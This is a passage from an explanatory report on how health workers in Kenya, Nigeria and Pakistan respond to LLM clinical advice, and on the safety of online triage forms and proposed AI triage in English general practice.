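The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged whether the advice was safe, whether the clinical officer had followed it, and whether the officer's response was justified. This table combines the published pathways.

| | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
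| Advice neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Response justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| Response not justified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

About 92% of the advice was safe, but clinical officers fully followed only 19.5% of all the advice, safe or unsafe. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

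At least 634 of these 716 unjustified responses (89%) were under-reliance, and at most 56 (8%) were over-reliance, even if following neutral advice counts as over-reliance. Clinical officers partly followed 573 alerts, and 487 of those responses were unjustified. Only 41 of the 573 alerts contained neutral or unsafe advice, so officers left out part of some sound advice in at least 446 of the 487. By the same reasoning, they rejected sound advice in at least 188 of the 214 unjustified refusals.

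But over-reliance was rare mainly because unsafe advice was rare. When the advice was unsafe, clinical officers followed at least part of it in 25 of 42 cases (60%). They fully followed 21% of unsafe advice and 20% of safe advice. They rejected unsafe advice outright more often than safe advice (40% against 22%), so they could partly tell the two apart, but not well enough to be a reliable check.

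Clinicians using the first version of the tool showed a similar pattern. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024. The LLM made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, a total of 58%, close to the 60% in the trial. Yet in 62% of all the consultations, they changed nothing in response to the AI. The same staff therefore relied on the tool too much in some cases and too little in many others.

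The 58% figure may be too high. About a third of the harmful outputs left out an important possible diagnosis, and a clinician who had also missed that diagnosis would appear to adopt the omission by doing nothing. The reviewers found no patient who was harmed as a result.

The panel may also have judged the clinical officers too harshly, because it worked from written records. A clinical officer may not write down that a drug is out of stock or that the patient can't afford a test. Consultations are also short, with a median of 11 minutes in the trial, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. She finds the AI's recommendations helpful about half the time and says that the others are seldom wrong. If half of the alerts seem unhelpful, it is understandable that clinical officers ignore some of them, even when most are technically correct.

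### Paired plans in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The researchers could check AI advice against more than the written notes. A worker interviewed each patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. This gave the researchers a plan from before the advice and one from after it for each of 660 patients.

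A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient without using either plan. Afterwards, the physician rated both plans without being told which was which. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. An early software error kept the plans in the same order for every patient, so the physicians' ratings cover only the later patients, about 450 in total.

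After receiving the LLM's advice, the workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. They reported that it had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians saw much less improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from 38% to 36%, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

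The laboratory results were also mixed. After reading the LLM's advice, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the LLM's advice was to treat only after a positive test, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug. Workers also added 27 anaemia tests, only one of which found anaemia, although about 11% of the patients screened had it. The LLM's advice was therefore no better at finding anaemia than randomly testing patients with symptoms. Workers added 15 tests for urinary tract infections, which found one case.

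### Which advice the workers followed

The LLM made about 3.8 recommendations for each patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each would move the worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would move it closer, 35% would move it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The workers followed 34% of all recommendations, and the published averages also give the rate at which they followed each type.

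| Type of recommendation | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the workers were barely better than chance at telling the LLM's good advice from its bad advice, even though the researchers had trained them to treat its feedback as potentially flawed and they had first committed to a plan of their own. They did best on advice to patients, which was a large part of their training, and fairly well on prescriptions, but had almost no ability to judge recommendations about tests.

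The physician's plan is an imperfect standard because the physicians missed most of the anaemia that the extra tests found. Some recommendations that moved a plan away from the physician's may therefore have been right. But the laboratory results, which don't depend on the physicians' opinions, show no clear improvement either.

### Why the written plans looked better

Three academic physicians reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, with two reviewing each case. In their ratings, the LLM's advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The ratings of the physicians who had examined the same patients showed a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers had chosen patients with a high risk of harm or a large change between plans, so the 16-point drop doesn't describe patients in general. But this selection can't explain the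 gap between the two groups of physicians, because both rated plans for the same patients.

One explanation is that a reviewer can judge only what somebody wrote down. Suppose a pregnant woman has a headache and the worker doesn't ask about her vision. The worker's first plan is to give a painkiller. The LLM suggests a safer dose and a follow-up date, and the worker adds both. A reviewer who reads only the notes would find the second plan clearly better. But a physician who talks to the woman learns that her vision is blurred and sees that both plans miss the danger.

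Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They replaced the worker's record of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, but still gave the LLM the worker's plan. The LLM's recommendations on tests improved somewhat, but the total number of recommendations that moved plans closer to the physician's plan hardly changed. Missing facts therefore seem to be only part of the problem, although the physician's notes may have been incomplete too.

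The other explanation concerns high blood pressure, which the LLM often prompted workers to do more about. The academic reviewers valued these prompts more than the treating physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risk. The treating physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The study's data can't show which group was right.

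The gap is similar in Kenya, where notes were clearly better but treatment failures did not clearly fall. Reviewing written notes is a particularly weak test of triage, because the notes won't show an emergency that nobody asked about.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Neither clinic study can show precisely how much a wrong recommendation misleads someone, because the researchers didn't control when the AI was wrong. Researchers did control this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations with serious errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the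 six cases.

The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. The flawed-advice group's averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If all of the harm came from the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on each of those cases.

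Participants could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial showed that a substantial course on AI didn't protect physicians from over-reliance. It had no group without AI, so it couldn't test whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

Staff with less training may be more likely to accept wrong AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI also misled inexperienced radiologists more than experienced ones. Neither source covers clinical officers or community health workers, who may be more sceptical of advice that doesn't suit local conditions.

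Reducing over-reliance can increase under-reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both among 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an LLM's help. The physicians switched to the LLM's answer 64% of the time when only the LLM was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when only they were right. When the advice came with a citation, they accepted correct advice more often (77%, compared with 34% without one) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, compared with 92%).

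A better signal would vary with the quality of the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a signal with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw the chatbot's usual accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with a score and a traffic light, both based on ratings by three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

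Penda's traffic light rates the clinician's notes, not the AI's own advice. A second light for the advice could help clinical officers decide which red alerts to question. But other LLMs may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves.

### Sending a chatbot's escalations to these staff

People who run a chatbot service that escalates cases to clinical officers or community health workers shouldn't assume that those workers will act on them. In the invented service with 50,000 messages, nurses acted properly on 90% of the flags they read, and 41% of people with emergencies reached care at the higher threshold. That figure would fall to 13% if the nurses' responses were justified only as often as Penda's staff's responses to red alerts. It would be 35% if following any part of the advice were enough.

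These numbers suggest a risk, but they can't be used to predict how clinical officers would respond to messages about patients at home. Many red alerts concern gaps in the notes, and a clinical officer would probably respond more readily to a message about heavy bleeding. On the other hand, a message about a woman at home is easier to leave for later than AI Consult's red alerts, which appear while the patient is in the room and which the clinical officer must acknowledge before continuing.

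The content of the escalation also matters. The alert that helped Njeri gave her something to check with a stethoscope, so she didn't have to trust the AI's conclusion. A chatbot could likewise pass on the woman's own words about her headache and vision and ask the clinical officer to measure her blood pressure. If it sent only a diagnosis and a treatment plan, the Nigerian results suggest that staff would struggle to judge whether the plan was sound. If it labelled her message routine, staff might not question the label.

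Some cases will also need a second handoff, from the health worker to a physician. The Nigerian workers said they would have referred 77% of their patients to a physician in normal practice, although the physicians considered only a third seriously ill. The patients were mostly adults, including many whom community health workers don't usually treat, so the share referred might be lower elsewhere. But if a service sends most of its urgent messages to workers who then refer the patients on, it adds a delay, and perhaps a journey, without resolving many cases. The community clinic in Kano always has a physician available by video or phone, but many public clinics don't.

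Services can't rely on these staff to report the AI's mistakes. In Nigeria, workers reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of consultations, perhaps because each report required a written explanation. Yet in a final survey, 10 of 18 said the LLM had made errors. Nearly all said they trusted its advice, although they had followed only a third of it. Like the ASHAs who described ASHABot as an authority, they may have expressed more trust than they acted on.

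All the evidence from clinics comes from older models. Penda's trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and the Nigerian fieldwork ended that month. Newer models probably give fewer unsafe recommendations and choose tests better, which would matter most in Nigeria, where much of the advice was poor. In Kenya, 92% of the advice in red alerts was already safe, and the larger problem was that clinical officers did not act on much of it.

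## General practice in England: online requests sorted by software and staff

In English general practice, someone often has to judge how urgent a problem is from a form the patient filled in at home, whereas the health worker who reads the AI's advice in the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics has the patient in the room. *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, published in July 2024 by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), reports that more than 95% of practices had software for online requests by 2022. Unlike tests on written vignettes, HSSIB's investigations and coroners' inquests can follow a real case to its end, and they show how failures happen but not how often.

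### How a request reaches a doctor

The first screen of an online form is meant to direct emergencies elsewhere. In April 2026, one practice's Accurx page, *What would you like help with?*, told patients with urgent problems to phone the practice, or NHS 111 if the practice was closed, and to call 999 in an emergency. Other patients could choose between "a health problem" and an admin or routine request.

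The patient then describes the problem in free text or by answering set questions. HSSIB heard that free text is easier to use but that patients often leave out facts a doctor needs, while set questions tend to follow one symptom at a time. If a pregnant woman with a headache and blurred vision started on the questions for a different symptom, she might never see one about her vision.

Some software refuses a request if the answers suggest an emergency, but patients can get around this. In *Survey of GP practices in England reveals over half of practices reporting* (2025), by the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, one practice described patients who immediately resubmitted the form with different answers to get it through. Patients also put medical problems on the wrong form. Practices reported requests for sick notes that described a serious decline in mental health,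 and an admin query from someone who should have called an ambulance. The Accurx page had paused medical requests but told visitors they could still send admin queries, which gives a sick person a reason to use the wrong form.

Several products that HSSIB's investigators saw also used AI to advise staff on triage. Staff varied in how well they understood what the AI did and how accurate it was, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule it. The investigators heard that it was unclear whether such software counts as a medical device. If a developer doesn't register it as one, it may get less safety scrutiny.

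Practices differ in who reads the requests. Carlisle Healthcare's *Death of Michael Huggon* (2024) describes a practice with about 38,500 patients, where about 70% of demand arrives through the online product eConsult. Receptionists ask people who phone or walk in structured questions and pass the answers to the central team that handles the online requests. A general practitioner (GP) reads every clinical request and chooses an appointment, another service, a prescription or further assessment. The practice gets about 600 requests on Mondays and 450 on other weekdays. At one minute each, Monday's requests take ten hours of GP time to read.

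Other practices save that time by having administrative staff sort requests first, which works only if the staff know what to pass on. Pulse's *Coroner concerns over large GP provider’s use of ‘call centres’* reports a coroner's concern that "care navigators" lacked clear triage guidance, after a toddler died of sepsis in 2022. The coroner identified a missed opportunity but did not find that it had caused her death.

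Practices' core hours end at 6.30pm, Monday to Friday, when NHS 111 and local out-of-hours services take over. Requests already in the queue aren't necessarily passed to those services. According to Pulse Today, the BMA has advised that practices may leave routine online requests until the next working morning. An emergency that looks routine, sent at 6.20pm on a Friday, could therefore go unread for almost 62 hours, as could a similar message in an American patient portal.

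### A second request that looked routine

HSSIB describes a patient who visited a practice, worried that a skin problem was cancer. Staff told the patient to fill in the online form, and the patient mentioned a history of skin cancer on it. A GP phoned the next day and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected at that point.

While waiting for the dermatology appointment, the patient sent a second request because the problem was getting worse, with signs of a more aggressive cancer. This time the patient didn't mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff assumed the specialists were already following the case and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP saw the patient and made an urgent referral, and the patient needed complex surgery.

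The local investigator attributed the delay partly to the software's questions and the way it worked with other systems to show a patient's history and earlier contacts. The investigator attributed the rest to the practice, which was short of staff and had not fitted the tool well into its other processes. Showing the two requests side by side would have made the deterioration easier to see, but the reader would still have needed to know what the new signs meant.

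HSSIB also found faults that had little to do with judging urgency. Where the software wasn't linked to patients' records, staff copied requests into them by hand and sometimes pasted them into the wrong person's notes. Some GPs trusted the forms so little that they insisted on seeing or speaking to every patient, which is safer for the patients they reach but removes most of the time saving. Others described "decision fatigue" from handling one request after another.

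The people at greatest risk may never send a request. In several parts of the country, patients wrongly believed they could get care only online, and some who couldn't use the form went without it. A study of missed emergencies among submitted forms would leave these patients out.

### Why few reports is weak reassurance

HSSIB found few serious incident reports that mentioned remote care, and it cites researchers who call safety incidents in remote care "extremely rare". But staff at the practices it visited described actual or potential harm from online tools and acknowledged that they hadn't always reported it.

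*Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* analysed 95 incidents, almost all involving telephone calls. This doesn't show that forms are safer, because most remote care at the time was by phone. In one case, which the researchers fictionalised, a breathless woman in her seventies phoned her surgery. The receptionist was distracted by a patient in the waiting room and forgot to list the woman for an emergency call, and the woman died that afternoon. An online form at least leaves a record that staff can find later.

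A failure can be too rare for any one practice to notice a pattern and still harm many people. Carlisle's figures work out to about 125,000 requests a year by all routes. If one in 100,000 led to serious harm, the practice would see roughly one case a year and might well treat it as a one-off. If practices throughout England received requests at the same rate, there would be about 2,000 cases a year.

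HSSIB recommended that NHS England, which runs the health service, evaluate the safety risks of online consultation tools. It also recommended that NHS England ensure regional health boards help practices choose and introduce the tools, because some earlier regional bodies had chosen them largely on price and the developer's sales pitch. NHS England's reply to the first recommendation, published in HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, said that such an evaluation might be important but that it "is not funded" to carry one out directly. It planned to explore ways of commissioning one by autumn 2025. NHS England had also reviewed the assurance process for one online tool and judged it robust by current procedures, but an assurance process does not measure how many urgent requests a practice misses.

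### Two deaths after a delay

Before these two deaths, one man had sent an email and the other man's wife had phoned. Neither used an online form, but both requests failed at steps that online requests must also go through.

*Allan Hamilton* (Mutch, 2024) describes a man who emailed his practice on 14 November 2023 to say that he was having trouble breathing and wanted advice. On 17 November the practice emailed to ask whether he still needed an appointment. He was found unresponsive at home two days later. He had died of pneumonia, and the coroner concluded that he would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on the day he wrote.

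The coroner criticised the practice for encouraging patients to make contact electronically when it had no system to track emails and no clear way to triage them. SSP Health, which owns the practice, disputes this in *SSP Response to Regulation 28* (2024). It says it never encouraged email and used separate online systems for triage, and it blames the delay on staff who didn't read the email within the usual 48 hours.

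Even by SSP Health's account, though, the practice could have left a breathless man waiting two days without breaking its own rule. The automatic reply to him promised a response within 48 hours and included a link to an online form for appointments. As the company quotes it, the reply did not mention emergencies. The reply now includes an instruction to call 999 for chest pain or shortness of breath.

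Hamilton's message never went through triage software, so no software misjudged it. An automated urgency check on the inbox might have caught the words about his breathing, but a receptionist who opened the message that morning would have caught them too. In its reply, the Department of Health and Social Care (2024) cited NHS guidance that requests should come into "a single flow" for assessment, so that none get lost. That guidance did not cover how practices should handle email.

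The second death involved the Carlisle practice, which already had such a flow. Michael Huggon, who was 75 and taking a blood thinner, was bleeding internally on 6 February 2024. This timeline combines the practice's account with *Michael Huggon* (Shaw, 2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.15pm | His wife phones to ask for a home visit |
| 4.50pm | A clinician decides that a doctor should call for more details |
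| 6.06pm | A GP calls, but it is too late for the practice to visit |
| After 6.30pm | The couple call NHS 111, where a recording warns of a 40-minute wait |
| About 9pm | An out-of-hours doctor arrives and advises hospital, which Huggon repeatedly declines |
| After midnight | He collapses and dies |

The coroner thought Huggon would most likely have survived if a doctor had seen and admitted him earlier. By the coroner's count, the couple's request passed through four call handlers or receptionists, a nurse and three doctors. Huggon was entitled to refuse admission, though the coroner suspected he was exhausted by then.

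The practice blamed workload for much of the delay. The BMA recommends at most 25 patient contacts a day for each GP, but Carlisle had not adopted this limit because it would restrict access. Under the limit, its 16.2 full-time-equivalent GPs could handle about 405 contacts a day, fewer than the 450 to 600 daily requests, although nurses, pharmacists and others handle some of those.

Carlisle has since set a target for a clinician to triage every request for an urgent home visit within 60 minutes. If Huggon's request had been triaged within that time and the wait after triage had been the same, a GP would have phoned him at about 4.30pm, two hours before closing. The practice also agreed to phone the out-of-hours service about unfinished urgent cases, instead of telling patients to start again with 111. Better software could have moved his request up the queue but not arranged that handover.

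Information from NHS 111 can also fail to reach a patient's GP record. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Mark Simpson Prevention of future deaths report* (2026) describes a man who told NHS 111 about chest pain that had lasted an estimated seven hours. His practice didn't add the report of that contact to his medical record, so a GP reading the record would not have known about it.

### The dispute over opening hours

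Before October 2025, many practices closed their online forms early or limited the number of requests each day. They told HSSIB that they did this for safety, because an unread request might contain an unknown risk. HSSIB's investigators watched a father come into one practice at 9.30 on a Tuesday morning because his son was ill. The online form had already closed and he couldn't get through by phone. The receptionist said there were no appointments left and told him to call 111.

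Since 1 October 2025, practices have had to keep their forms open from 8am to 6.30pm for routine and non-urgent requests. The government argued that moving these requests online would free phone lines for urgent calls, The Independent reported. Ministers also wanted to end the "8am scramble" for appointments. They had promised "necessary safeguards" against patients sending urgent requests online by mistake.

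The BMA argued that these safeguards were never put in place. In September 2025 its GP committee voted to enter a formal dispute, and *GPs in England vote to enter into dispute with the Government* (BMA, 2025) warned that online systems can't distinguish urgent from non-urgent queries. Noora Health's TRACE caught most emergencies in its test, so that warning is too sweeping, but TRACE missed enough to justify the doctors' worry.

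The two sides also seem to have had different safeguards in mind. In a letter quoted in BMA's *DHSC/NHSE engagement with IT software providers and solutions to ‘necessary safeguards’* (2025), the health department accepted on-screen messages telling patients with urgent problems to phone or walk in. Such messages help only patients who know their problem is urgent. The BMA wanted software changes, more staff, and permission to suspend online triage when a practice was overwhelmed.

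In November the BMA published its survey of 1,341 practices, 22% of those in England. Of these, 73% had changed how they worked because of the new rule, and 42% had cut face-to-face appointments. Seventy per cent had received medically inappropriate requests, mostly urgent ones marked as routine. One patient had a high fever, was breathless and could not get out of bed. The patient sent a form at 6.20, ten minutes before closing, and needed an ambulance and treatment for sepsis.

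The survey is good evidence that urgent cases reach the routine queue, but it doesn't show how often they do. A practice that had received one such request could count towards the 70%, and Carlisle handles about 2,400 requests a week. The BMA was a party to the dispute, and practices with complaints had more reason to respond. The headline finding that over half saw harm to patient care may also refer only to practices that had changed how they worked, which would make it about 40% of all respondents. The survey appeared seven weeks after the change, too soon to test the BMA's earlier prediction that any surge in demand would be temporary (Pulse, *All-day online consultations will only cause ‘temporary’ GP demand spike, says BMA*).

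The government has the better argument against daily caps, which give places to the patients who apply first, regardless of how sick they are. But doctors are right that an open form is dangerous if nobody is reading it. Requests that arrive faster than staff can clear them also delay care for emergencies, and a receptionist on the phone can notice that someone is struggling to breathe. A rule on how soon a trained person must first read each request would address the danger more directly than a rule on opening hours, though practices would need enough staff to meet it.

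Practices have had to comply in the meantime, because BMA guidance warned that they would otherwise risk breach notices. The dispute has since widened, and from May 2026 the BMA urged practices to take collective action over the 2026/27 contract the government had imposed. The BMA says the dispute centres on a promise to negotiate a new national contract, so better safeguards on the forms would probably not end it.

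### AI triage in the NHS App

Under national plans, software would do more of this sorting. HSSIB describes a 2022 plan to make the NHS App, which patients already use for prescriptions and records, the "front door" to the health service. In 2024, some practices' online forms still weren't available through the app. In its 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025, the government promised to add an AI tool, My NHS GP, to advise people on non-urgent problems and direct them to the right service.

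The word "non-urgent" raises the same difficulty as the online forms, because the tool would have to recognise people who had wrongly classed themselves as non-urgent. NHS England was revising the safety standards that software suppliers and NHS organisations must follow, including for AI products, and aimed to publish the revised versions by autumn 2026. It warned that the government's decision to abolish it and merge its work into the health department might affect these plans.

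Because the NHS runs the hospitals, it is in an unusually good position to find out how many emergencies such a tool misses. It could count the people who went to an emergency department within three days of the app advising them to stay at home, and have GPs review those conversations without seeing the software's recommendation.
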